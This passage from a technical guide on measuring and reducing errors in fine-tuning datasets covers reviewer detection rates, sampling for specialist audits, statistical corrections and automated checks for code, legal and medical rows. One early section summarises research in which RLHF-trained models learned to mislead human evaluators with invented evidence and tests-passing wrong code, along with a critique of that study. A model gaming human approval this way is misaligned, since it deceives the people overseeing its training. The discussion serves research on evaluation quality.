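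The 78% figure depends on each reviewer's misses being unrelated to the others'. In the holiday experiment, 45 of the 66 developers who had the negative-number version never found the flaw, even after the warning, so adding another developer of the same kind would often not have helped. Suppose again that half the errors are familiar, with a 70% chance that a reviewer catches each one, and half are unfamiliar, with a 10% chance. Three reviewers then catch 97% of the familiar errors but only 27% of the unfamiliar ones, or 62% overall, so they miss 189 wrong rows instead of 108. In the worst case, all the reviewers notice exactly the same errors, and the catch rate stays at 40% however many reviewers the curator adds.

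Reviewers with different training are less likely to miss the same errors. A cardiologist and a pharmacist will probably catch more errors in a row about heart drugs than two cardiologists would.

### Answers that models learn to make convincing

A detection rate can fall later if a developer trains the drafting model on reviewers' approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models with automatic rewards meant to imitate human approval, then asked people to judge the models' answers. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to check a program. These are the shares of wrong answers that they caught:

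| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks themselves. In the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote.

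In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on the size of the effect. They found that the training code had cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model never saw the passage. The language model could therefore learn to sound right but could rarely learn to answer correctly. When they fixed these faults in one of the reading set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model stopped gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with people. The original team told them that the limited information was part of the design.

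Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. They may be more relevant to unqualified reviewers, since a person who can't tell a right dose from a wrong one is much like a reward model that was never given the passage. The comparison is imperfect because a current model can often win approval by giving the right dose. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate support. Training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading half-truths. However, the paper measured misleading language, not how many errors people miss.

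A curator should therefore repeat the seeding test whenever the drafting model changes, with seeds in the new model's style.

### Deciding who may approve what

The detection rate that a field requires depends on how many of its rows are wrong and how many errors the curator can tolerate:

required detection rate = 1 − (target error rate ÷ share of rows wrong).

To bring the error rate down to 0.5% in every field, reviewers must catch 75% of the errors in medicine, 87.5% in law and 95% in code security, assuming each error is then corrected properly. An ordinary reviewer working alone catches 40%, so none should approve data alone in any of these fields. Three reviewers would catch 78% if their blind spots were unrelated, which is enough for medicine, but 62% is more realistic and falls short. In law, five reviewers would reach the target if they missed errors independently. If they shared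 the blind spots described above, even ten would miss 21 of the 120 errors, and they would flag 18% of the correct rows.

Ordinary reviewers can still flag rows in every field, and they can approve the kinds of row on which their measured detection rate is high enough. Specialists should approve the rest, such as answers that depend on a state's deadline or on the choice of random-number generator. Specialists should also be tested with seeded errors, because their qualifications don't establish how many errors they catch. The curator should judge any group by the lower end of the estimated range for its detection rate. In law, reviewers would have to catch 94 of 100 seeded errors before that lower end reached 87.5%.

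Setting these permissions for groups is safer than setting them for individuals, at least at first, because someone who catches 4 of 10 seeds could have a true catch rate between 17% and 69%. Removing a few unusual reviewers may not change much. When Borgohain and Mariathas excluded the votes of seven outlying physicians, the share of disputed cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. To use the formula, the curator also has to estimate the share of wrong rows in each field from a specialist audit.

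## Sampling rows for specialist review

A curator can use specialist judgements to estimate how many rows are wrong, or to find wrong rows and fix them. These aims conflict because checking the rows most likely to be wrong finds more errors but gives a poor estimate of how many there are overall. In the example dataset, the curator has 600 judgements for 10,000 rows. For now, we assume that specialists are always right.

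### How many rows to check

Suppose a specialist checks *n* randomly chosen rows and finds no errors. If a share *p* of the dataset is wrong, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

For 300 clean rows the limit is just under 1%, so the dataset could still contain almost 100 wrong rows. This limit holds only if the checker notices every error in the sample. If an ordinary reviewer who catches 40% of errors passes the same 300 rows, the 1% limit applies only to errors that this reviewer can see. The limit for all errors is 1% ÷ 0.4, or 2.5%.

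Low error targets take many rows to confirm. To rule out an error rate of 0.5% or more among the 3,000 legal rows, a specialist would have to check about 540 of them and find no errors, which would use most of the budget. (The shortcut gives 600, but it ignores the share of the field's rows that the sample covers.) Even good data would often fail this test. If only 7 legal rows were wrong, half the permitted number, a sample of 540 would include at least one of them three times out of four.

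Published audits are often much smaller. LEGIT is a dataset of 24,406 legal reasoning problems that a language model extracted from Korean court judgments. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) corrected the 300 test problems by hand but left the 24,106 training problems uncorrected. They then inspected 50 random training problems. One was unanswerable because many of its facts were in an attachment missing from the model's input, and three were only partly answerable. They concluded that the quality of the automatic labelling was reasonable.

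One unanswerable problem in 50 is 2%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6%, so the training set could contain from 12 to about 2,570 unanswerable problems. If partly answerable problems count too, the interval is 2.2% to 19.2%. The inspection's conclusion about quality may well be right, but a sample of 50 rows is too small to establish it.

A larger inspection would have been affordable. For a separate test, Lee and colleagues paid lawyers about $187 an hour to grade model answers, which took about nine minutes per problem. At that rate, inspecting 300 training problems would cost around $8,100. If 2% of those were unanswerable, the upper limit would fall to 4.3%.

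### Dividing the judgements among fields

The three fields in the example have different error rates, so the curator can do better than sampling the whole dataset at random. The usual approach is to sample each field separately, then weight each field's error rate by its share of the rows. The variance of the combined estimate, which measures how much it would differ from one sample to the next, is the sum over fields of

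(field's share of rows)² × σ² ÷ n,

where *n* is the number of judgements in the field and σ measures how much its rows vary. When each row is either right or wrong, σ = √(p(1 − p)), which is close to zero if nearly all rows are correct and highest if half are wrong.

One more judgement in a field lowers the variance of the estimate by about (share)² × σ² ÷ n². If this reduction were larger in code than in medicine, the curator could improve the estimate by moving a judgement from medicine to code. At the best split, the reductions are equal, so *n* is proportional to the field's number of rows times σ. Statisticians call this split Neyman allocation.

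| Field | Rows | σ | Rows × σ | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 4,000 | 0.140 | 560 | 164 |
| Law | 3,000 | 0.196 | 588 | 172 |
| Code security | 3,000 | 0.300 | 900 | 264 |

Medicine has the most rows but gets the fewest judgements, because almost all its rows are correct. This allocation modestly reduces the 95% margin on the overall error rate, from ±1.7 points with a simple random sample to ±1.6, about the same reduction as adding 80 judgements to the random sample.

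Cost and harm change the split more. If verdicts cost more in some fields than in others, the curator divides each field's number by the square root of its price per verdict. If errors are more severe in some fields, the curator also multiplies it by the severity of that field's errors, which minimises uncertainty about the total harm instead of about the number of errors.

| Assumption | Medicine | Law | Code |
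|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cost and severity | 164 | 172 | 264 |
| A legal verdict costs four times as much | 127 | 67 | 205 |
| A medical error does three times the harm | 318 | 111 | 171 |

The middle line spends the price of 600 medical or code verdicts, so it buys fewer verdicts in total.

All these splits are designed to estimate one overall error rate, so they can leave a single field poorly measured. With 164 medical judgements, specialists would find about three errors, which is compatible with any rate from 0.4% to 5.3%. A curator with a separate target for medicine needs to choose the medical sample size to meet that target.

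The formula also needs error rates that a real curator doesn't know yet. A pilot sample can provide estimates, but a pilot of 50 medical rows has a 36% chance of containing no errors, which would make σ zero and give medicine no further judgements. A simple fix is to add one imaginary wrong row and one imaginary correct row to each field's pilot. An error-free pilot then counts as 1 wrong row in 52, which gives a σ of 0.137, close to the true 0.140.

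In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid a pilot by having a small model answer each test question ten times and estimating σ from how consistent the answers are. They add 0.75 to every σ. Since σ can't exceed 0.5, no group can get more than 1.67 times as many judgements per row as another. Even with this limit, the method reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) by up to 28% compared with uniform random sampling. They tested it only on questions with a known answer, so it may work less well on long expert advice.

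### Correcting the ordinary reviewers' count

The ordinary reviewers have already read all 10,000 rows and flagged 3.9% of them. That figure includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors, but a curator who knows how often each occurs can work back to the error rate. If *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share flagged = d × p + f × (1 − p).

Solving for *p*, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does step by step, gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

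p = (share flagged − f) ÷ (d − f) = (0.039 − 0.02) ÷ (0.40 − 0.02) = 0.05.

The result is the true error rate of 5.0%, but in practice *d* and *f* are estimates. The test with 100 seeded errors only placed *d* between 31% and 50%, which gives an error rate between 4.0% and 6.6%.

Uncertainty in the false alarm rate affects the result far more. The test with 200 correct rows placed *f* between 0.8% and 5%, so the corrected error rate could be anywhere from 8.0% to below zero. Because most rows are correct, a one-point mistake in *f* changes the corrected rate by 2.5 points, while a one-point mistake in *d* changes it by only 0.13.

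Real evaluations have run into this problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating one of the two rates for a film catalogue, and three of its four corrected results fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic checker flagged nothing in a batch where people had confirmed 23 defects, and the formula can't recover any errors from a count of zero.

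The correction can matter a lot even with a good checker. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether two peer reviews of a paper made the same criticism. The model had a detection rate of 87.1% and a false alarm rate of 3.2%. At those rates, the correction lowers a raw figure of 5% to 2.1%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that combines all the uncertainties. Rewritten for error rates, with *s* for the share flagged, it is

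variance = [s(1 − s)/N + p²d(1 − d)/m₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₂] ÷ (d − f)².

Here *N* is the number of rows the reviewers read, *m*₁ the number of seeded errors and *m*₂ the number of confirmed correct rows. With *N* = 10,000, *m*₁ = 100 and *m*₂ = 200, the 95% margin is ±5.1 points. A random sample of 600 specialist judgements has a margin of ±1.7 points, so it estimates the error rate much more precisely than 10,000 corrected verdicts from ordinary reviewers.

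More test rows would help, especially correct ones. The best mix here is about 5.4 correct rows for each seeded error, but even 600 test rows in that proportion would leave a margin of ±3.5. Lee, Zeng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AI judges. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat an estimate made directly from the same human labels. One judge was accurate enough to do so on an easier benchmark.

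The correction is therefore most useful when earlier tests have established both rates precisely, but those tests have to match the new data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the error from any mismatch grows as d − f shrinks. When one AI judge graded biology answers, d − f was 0.38 for answers by one model and 0.09 for answers by another. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one. A curator shouldn't use a detection rate measured on legal rows to correct the count for code.

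### Combining the screen with specialist verdicts

The automatic screen offers another source of cheap labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine machine labels on every row with expert labels on a few. Their method uses the expert labels to measure the machine's average error, then subtracts that error from the machine's overall figure:

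estimate = screen's rate on all rows − (screen's rate on the sample − specialists' rate on the sample).

The screen flags 825 rows, or 8.25% of the dataset. In a typical random sample of 600 rows, it also flags 8.25%, but specialists find 30 wrong rows, or 5.0%. The screen's figure is therefore 3.25 points too high, and the estimated error rate for the dataset is 8.25% − 3.25 points = 5.0%.

In a typical sample this adds nothing, because the specialists' own figure is already right. But suppose that by chance the sample contains 36 wrong rows (6%) and the screen flags 54 (9%). The screen flags a larger share of this sample than of the whole dataset (8.25%), which suggests that the sample has a higher error rate than the dataset. Subtracting the 3-point gap between the screen's 9% and the specialists' 6% from 8.25% gives an estimate of 5.25%, which is closer to the truth than the specialists'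 6%.

However, the screen's mistakes also add noise. It disagrees with specialists on 6.25% of rows, mostly through false alarms, and this makes the margin ±2.0 points, wider than the ±1.7 from ignoring the screen altogether. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight, λ:

estimate = specialists' rate + λ × (screen's rate on all rows − screen's rate on the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the screen. The best weight depends on how closely the screen's flags track the specialists' verdicts. Here it is about 0.41, which narrows the margin of error to ±1.5 points. Reaching that margin without the screen would take 816 judgements on randomly sampled rows.

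*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing sample sizes for this kind of method. In the example, a margin of ±1 point would take about 1,820 random judgements without the screen and 1,340 with it.

According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the method remains valid when the screen's labels are poor, but only if nobody used the sampled rows to build the screen. If engineers tuned the screen on the same 600 verdicts, it would look more accurate on those rows than it is on the rest, and the margin of error would be too narrow.

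The curator can get the same benefit more simply by drawing separate random samples of flagged and unflagged rows, in proportion to their numbers, and taking a weighted average of the two error rates. In the example this also gives ±1.5 points, with no λ to calculate. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found much the same on real data. Once they had sorted items into ten groups by automatic score and sampled each group in proportion to its size, even the best linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5.3%. A curator should probably start with this kind of grouping. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines grouping with a correction in each group, which may help if the groups are broad.

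### Estimating errors from the overlap of two reviewers

Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, can estimate the number of errors from two reviewers' findings. Suppose two reviewers read the same rows independently. After a specialist has removed their false alarms, one has found 60 errors, the other has found 50, and 20 are on both lists. The reviewer with 50 errors caught 20 of the other's 60, or one-third. If that reviewer also caught one-third of all errors, the total is 50 ÷ ⅓ = 150. In general,

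total errors = (errors found by A × errors found by B) ÷ errors found by both.

Together the reviewers found 90 different errors, so about 60 remain. Chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% range of roughly 110 to 190.

The method assumes that one reviewer finding an error doesn't change the chance that the other will find it. But reviewers with shared blind spots tend to catch the same familiar errors, so their lists overlap more than the method assumes and the estimated total is too low. Suppose the 500 errors in the example dataset are the earlier half-and-half mix of familiar errors (70% caught) and unfamiliar ones (10% caught). Each reviewer finds 200 errors and 125 are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of 320. If the same bias affected the estimate of 150, the true total would be about 234.

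If a pharmacist mostly finds wrong doses and a cardiologist mostly finds wrong diagnoses, their lists will overlap little and the formula will overestimate the total number of errors. For reviewers with similar training, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

### Random, risk-weighted and adaptive samples

A sample that is good for estimating the error rate finds few errors to fix. In the example, 350 of the screen's 825 flagged rows are wrong, or 42%, compared with 150 of the 9,175 unflagged rows, or 1.6%. The following table compares five ways to spend the 600 judgements:

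| Rows that specialists check | Errors found | Margin on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 at random from the whole dataset | 30 | ±1.7 points |
| 164 medical, 172 legal and 264 code | 37 | ±1.6 points |
| 156 flagged and 444 unflagged | 73 | ±1.3 points |
| 300 flagged and 300 unflagged | 132 | ±1.4 points |
| 600 flagged | 255 | No estimate |

The 156–444 split is Neyman allocation applied to the screen's flags. With the even split, precision is only slightly lower and specialists find nearly twice as many errors, so it is a sensible choice for a curator who wants both. Within each half, the curator should still choose rows at random and include all three fields.

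A risk-weighted sample needs reweighting before anyone reports an error rate from it. In the even split, 22% of the checked rows are wrong, but this overstates the dataset's error rate because flagged rows make up half the sample and only 8.25% of the dataset. Weighting each half by its share of the dataset gives an estimated error rate of 0.0825 × 42.4% + 0.9175 × 1.6% = 5.0%.

Checking only flagged rows finds the most errors but provides no information about the 9,175 unflagged rows, where 150 errors remain. The review sample must therefore always include some unflagged rows drawn at random. Even 150 such rows would put some limit on the estimate of remaining errors. If specialists found no errors in them, the full set of unflagged rows could still contain up to about 180.

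Real scores can mislead in this way. Liu, Zou and colleagues used an automatic judge's confidence to allocate human labels for 19 question-answering systems. This reduced the mean squared error for 13 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but increased it by 71.7% for one. The judge rated the answers in that system's top-scoring group as almost certainly good, so the method cut the group's share from 25 labels to 5, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. Subtle errors are likely to cause the same failure, because they look correct to an automatic judge too.

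An adaptive sample uses early verdicts to choose later rows. The curator might spend 150 judgements on a pilot, calculate the error rate in each group, then use those rates to divide the other 450 judgements among the groups. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested this approach, keeping the new allocation fairly close to the one based on scores alone. It improved the estimates for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of eight comparisons on other data. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, because the pilot verdicts had influenced which rows they sampled next. For a single audit of 600 rows, the second round may not be worth the extra work.

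*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) extends Neyman's idea from groups to single rows, giving each row its own chance of selection. The method also has to estimate each row's contribution to the uncertainty from model predictions, so it could make the same mistake with confident wrong answers.

Scheduling can also be adaptive. In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) studied a project in which paid annotators labelled 22 persuasion techniques in memes. An expert checked about 100 memes a week and discussed the mistakes with the team. Error rates fell after the first weeks, but there was no control group, so practice alone might explain some of the fall. The feedback worked better on wrong labels than on missed techniques. This is discouraging for curators, because reviewers also miss subtle errors.

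Bassi and colleagues then modelled when the expert should step in. After an expert finds *Z* errors, their model lowers the annotators' error rate from *p* to

p ÷ (1 + bZ),

where *b* measures how much they learn from each error. They set *b* to 0.00046. If annotators get 80% of decisions wrong and the expert checks 362 decisions, the expert finds about 290 errors and the rate falls to 71%. The model weighs the expert's fee against the cost of the errors that accumulate between visits. It put the cost of the best schedule at 4,716, compared with 5,469 for the fixed intervals in the actual project, a saving of 14%. They warn against taking this comparison literally, since nobody has run the project on the new schedule. The principle is still reasonable: specialists should check a new team often and an accurate one less often, while continuing to check some random rows in case its accuracy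 drops.

### When specialists make mistakes

So far we have assumed that specialists are always right. Suppose instead that they catch 85% of errors and wrongly flag 1% of correct rows. In code, where 10% of rows are wrong, they would report an error rate of 9.4%. In medicine, where 2% are wrong, they would report 2.7%. As errors become rarer, false alarms distort the reported rate more and missed errors distort it less.

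This becomes a serious problem after repair. If the legal data met its 0.5% target, these specialists would still report a 1.4% error rate. Most of the errors they reported would be false alarms, because they would report a 1% error rate even on perfect data.

A second specialist can remove most of the false alarms by checking each flagged row independently and discussing any disagreement with the first. This takes about 31 extra judgements for a random sample of 600 but about 117 for the even split, so the curator should reserve part of the budget for it. Rechecking rows that specialists passed is much less efficient, because 100 of them would contain fewer than one missed error on average. Seeding errors is a more efficient way to measure what specialists miss. The curator can then apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the specialists' own figures.

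### A few good labels or many cheap ones

Specialists can also label data for training, and then the question is whether a few of their labels teach a model more than many cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested this on simple classification tasks with two possible answers. Their cheap labels came from a small language model and cost a tenth as much as correct labels, which they priced at a notional $1. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget:

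| Budget | Best accuracy | Cheap labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a very small budget, cheap labels were best because the model needed enough examples to learn the task. At medium budgets the model gained from both cheap and correct labels, and at large budgets correct labels were best. The percentages are shares of labels, not of money, so at $257 the correct labels were a tenth of the mix but took about half the budget.

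Larger models needed fewer examples. A few hundred correct labels were not reliably enough for Llama-3 8B on a general-knowledge test, while GPT-4o-mini reached high accuracy with 16. This suggests that specialist labels become the better buy sooner as models improve. However, Mallen and Belrose were mostly drawing out knowledge the models already had. A model that has never learned Virginia's deposit deadline can't learn it from 16 correct answers about something else. Mallen and Belrose also didn't test for accuracy above 99%, which a target of 0.5% wrong answers requires.

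Later methods try to use each specialist label where it helps most. *RLTHF* (2025) uses a model to label preference data, then sends people the examples whose labels seem least reliable. It automatically reverses some labels that look clearly backwards, which is risky if the correct answer looks wrong. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) chooses questions and experts together, considering what each expert would charge for each question. *REALM* (2026) keeps all the labels but accounts for how often each annotator is right, so that the model doesn't simply absorb the errors of the least accurate annotators. It works with a fixed set of possible answers, such as multiple choice, and not with written advice.

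*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) gets more from each judgement by asking experts to improve the written instructions for AI annotators instead of correcting single rows. It sends experts the cases on which several models disagree, so they would never see an error that all the models share. A random sample could still include such an error. If a specialist reviewing that sample noticed California's 21-day deadline in an answer about Virginia, the curator could add a rule to the guideline and search the whole dataset for the same mistake.

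## Checking facts, citations and code by machine

Six hundred specialist judgements cover 6% of the example dataset, while a program can check all 10,000 rows overnight. Some programs look up a fact or run the code, and others, mostly language models, evaluate the answer directly. Both kinds check whether a row is wrong but don't measure how much it would change the trained model's behaviour.

### Code

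Tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected result. They check whether code works, so the password-reset function that used Python's `random` module would pass despite its security flaw. Static analysis reads code without running it and looks for patterns known to be dangerous. Bandit, a free tool for Python, has a rule against using `random` for secrets and would flag that function. It would also flag a harmless program that picks a quiz question at random. Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes, which works well for finding memory errors in languages such as C.

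None of these methods easily detects a missing rule about who may do what. Suppose a web page shows an invoice to anyone who changes the number in the address bar. The page doesn't crash or call a suspicious function, and it passes any test that only requests the customer's own invoice. To catch the flaw, a tool would need a rule that customers may see only their own invoices. The holiday-booking program that accepted negative numbers had a similar flaw, which most developers missed too.

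Static analysis also misses many flaws that it could in principle find. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested several analysers on real C programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. The analysers missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities. Combining analysers cut this to between 30% and 69%, but flagged more of the code. Training answers are much shorter than these programs, which may make them easier to analyse. But many are fragments that don't run on their own, so a curator has to write the missing parts before testing or fuzzing them.

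### Law

A program can catch invented cases in a legal answer by looking up each cited case in a court database. It can also compare direct quotations with the original word for word, but a person has to check paraphrases. Checking whether a case is still good law requires a citator, a service that records how later courts have treated each decision. The answer that relied on *Chevron* would pass the first two checks but fail the citator check.

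Citators also make mistakes. Hellyer (2018), in *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy*, compared three commercial citators on citations in which a later court had treated an earlier case negatively. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of them, and BCite missed or mislabelled more than two-thirds. The services may have improved since then.

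Citation checks can't detect when an answer applies a real, current law too broadly. HIPAA and GINA are both in force, so the answer about ancestry DNA tests would pass even though it misstates what they cover. The checks also can't verify a claim that cites no source, such as "Your landlord has 21 days," unless the curator requires every deadline to come with its statute or compares it with a table of deadlines by state.

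### Medicine

For medical rows, a program can compare each dose with a permitted range, search a database for drugs that interact badly, and check whether a newer guideline has replaced the one cited. The nosebleed answer would pass all three checks because its aspirin dose is normal, it mentions no other drug, and it cites no guideline. The aspirin is wrong because of the patient's complaint, which none of the checks covers.

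Range checks also miss many wrong numbers. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) is a test built from calculations that hospital physicists do, such as radiation doses and the thickness of shielding walls. Half of the calculations to be checked contained a planted error. A simple program that flagged any result outside the usual range caught 37% of the errors and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct results. Most of the errors were large, with 85% changing the result by at least 5%. A range check can miss even a large error because a dose that is badly wrong for one patient may be normal for another.

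Redoing the calculation is a stronger check where the method is fixed. A program that calculated the base deficit from the patient's pH and bicarbonate would have caught the wrong 40 in the sodium bicarbonate row, but it would repeat any mistake in its own instructions. Nusrat compared the code that produced the reference answers with a second implementation on 60,000 problems, and the results were practically identical. But both programs followed the same written specification, which departed from the official shielding report on one rule and left another point unspecified. Nusrat found this only after the test runs, by reading the report.

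Fixed rules can raise many false alarms too. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) compares how well a set of rules and a trained language model find inconsistencies in X-ray reports. The rules caught 85.5% of the inconsistencies and wrongly flagged 24.4% of the consistent cases, while the model caught 97.7% and wrongly flagged 0.6%.

### Finding label errors statistically

When each row has a label from a fixed list, a curator can look for errors without knowing anything about the subject. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021) described the best-known method in *Confident Learning*. The curator splits the dataset into parts, for example five, trains a classifier on four and uses it to predict the labels in the fifth. This is repeated until every row has a prediction from a classifier trained without it. A row is suspect if the classifier confidently predicts a label different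 from the one the row already has.

Each label has its own threshold for "confidently":

threshold for a label = the classifier's average probability for that label, over all rows that carry it.

Suppose a dataset labels functions as safe or vulnerable, and the classifier gives "vulnerable" an average probability of 0.70 across the functions labelled vulnerable. That average is the threshold, so the method flags a function labelled safe if its probability of being vulnerable is 0.85, but not if it is 0.60. Each label has its own threshold because a classifier may be less confident about some labels than others. Counting the flagged functions for each pair of labels also gives an estimate of how often annotators confuse the two.

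The method works when errors are scattered, because the correct rows outnumber them. It fails when the classifier learns the annotators' mistake. In the earlier example, 15 of the 20 rows on security deposits in Virginia gave California's deadline of 21 days. A classifier trained on those rows would learn that 21 days is correct, so it would pass the 15 wrong rows and flag the 5 correct ones. A curator who accepted its corrections would make all 20 rows wrong. The same would happen on a larger scale with BigVul, the vulnerability dataset in which only 25% of the "vulnerable" labels were right.

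A model that has never trained on the dataset's labels avoids this problem. Nahum and colleagues had four language models relabel four datasets of short texts, using four differently worded prompts, and averaged the probabilities. Where the most probable label differed from the original, two experts judged the texts in random order without seeing either label. Depending on the dataset, the models' label differed from the original for 17.5% to 39.4% of texts, and the experts agreed with the models in 28% to 62% of those cases. When the models' confidence was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the differences were real label errors, so a curator with little specialist time should start with those.

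The study doesn't show what share of all label errors the models found, because the experts rechecked only the labels on which models and annotators disagreed. Any mistake that both made stayed hidden. The reported figures of 6% to 21% are the shares of labels that turned out to be wrong, although Nahum and colleagues write in one caption that the models "detect between 6% and 21% of label errors". Models can share a mistake with annotators without seeing their labels, because both may have learned it from the same textbooks. Using more models makes the verdicts steadier but doesn't help with an error that all of them learned.

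### Language models as error detectors

A language model can also judge written answers, which aren't chosen from a fixed list of labels. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic. The translation is technical, and errors are easy to overlook. In one item, the English sentence meant that a vacation is relaxing if it has beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but the formula meant that every relaxing vacation has them. Two reviewers trained in logic checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, and about 42% of the formulas in each set were wrong.

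Ordinary software could find some of these errors. In FOLIO, 10.5% of the items broke the rules of the notation, such as by having unmatched brackets, but another 32% were valid formulas with the wrong meaning. FOLIO also labels whether each conclusion follows from its premises. When the researchers ran an automatic theorem prover on the original formulas, its result contradicted the label 18% of the time. A contradiction shows that an item contains an error, but not which part is wrong.

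The researchers then had three language models label each formula right, wrong or uncertain, and rewrite any they didn't label right. The best of the three, Google's Gemma 4, marked only about 3% of FOLIO's correct formulas as wrong. It labelled roughly half of the items in each dataset right, and more than 97% of those were correct. A human reviewer can therefore check the uncertain items first, then those marked wrong, and those marked right last. In a simulation with a reviewer who never makes a mistake, FOLIO reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer had checked about 20% of it, and MALLS after about 5%. In random order, the reviewer would have had to check 76%.

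Those savings come partly from the model's rewriting. MALLS started at 58% accuracy, so a reviewer who fixed 5% of the items could have raised it to 63% at most, and Gemma's own corrections must account for the rest. Such rewriting is worthwhile when 42% of a dataset is wrong. But on a third dataset, which was already correct, the three models' rewrites introduced errors into up to 5% of the formulas. At that rate, rewriting the 9,500 correct rows in the example dataset would add as many as 475 errors to the original 500. A curator with mostly correct data should use the flags to choose which rows specialists see, but shouldn't accept the rewrites unread.

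### Models and doctors on medical errors

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of medical error detection and contains 3,848 clinical texts. Each text is either correct or has one wrong sentence about a diagnosis, a treatment or the microbe causing an infection. Some texts come from exam questions with a wrong answer written in, and others are real hospital notes that medical students altered. Two doctors judged 569 of the 925 test texts, with accuracies of 79.6% and 71.6%. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 70.2%.

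OpenAI's o1-preview caught between 93% and 100% of each type of error, while the first doctor caught between 72% and 83%. But the model's overall accuracy was only 67.5%. Since it caught about 95% of the errors, it must also have flagged roughly 62% of the correct texts. A model can flag that many correct texts and still have respectable accuracy if half of the texts in the dataset are wrong. If only 5% were wrong, about 7 in 100 of its flags would mark actual errors.

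The prompt caused part of the problem. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, had a program repeatedly rewrite the instructions to GPT-5 and keep the versions that worked best on practice texts. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 78.5%, above the second doctor's and just below the first's. The best prompt instructed the model to be conservative and to accept any reasonable treatment, even if it would have chosen another. The researchers developed the prompt entirely on exam-based texts, yet accuracy on the hospital notes rose even more, by 15 points.

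Published scores can hide the flagging habit. Many papers report F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are real errors) with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate).

If half of the texts are wrong, a program that flags every text has a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 100%, for an F1 of 0.67. *MedRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.852 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.818 for GPT-5 on a filtered set of MEDEC texts. These scores are less impressive than they look, because flagging every text in that set would score 0.693. There is also reason for some caution about MEDEC itself, because only 458 of the 597 texts that Iwase and colleagues screened with a language model passed the quality check.

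Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, used a fairer test based on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence, one note wrong and the other right. They showed the model each note separately, and it had to flag the wrong one and pass the right one. Random guessing would achieve this 25% of the time, and 13 of 15 open models did worse. The small Gemma 3-4B caught 94% of the errors but passed only 7% of the correct notes, yet it had one of the three highest F1 scores on the MEDEC texts. GPT-5 mini judged both notes correctly in 42.3% of the MEDEC pairs, compared with 24.3% for the best open model.

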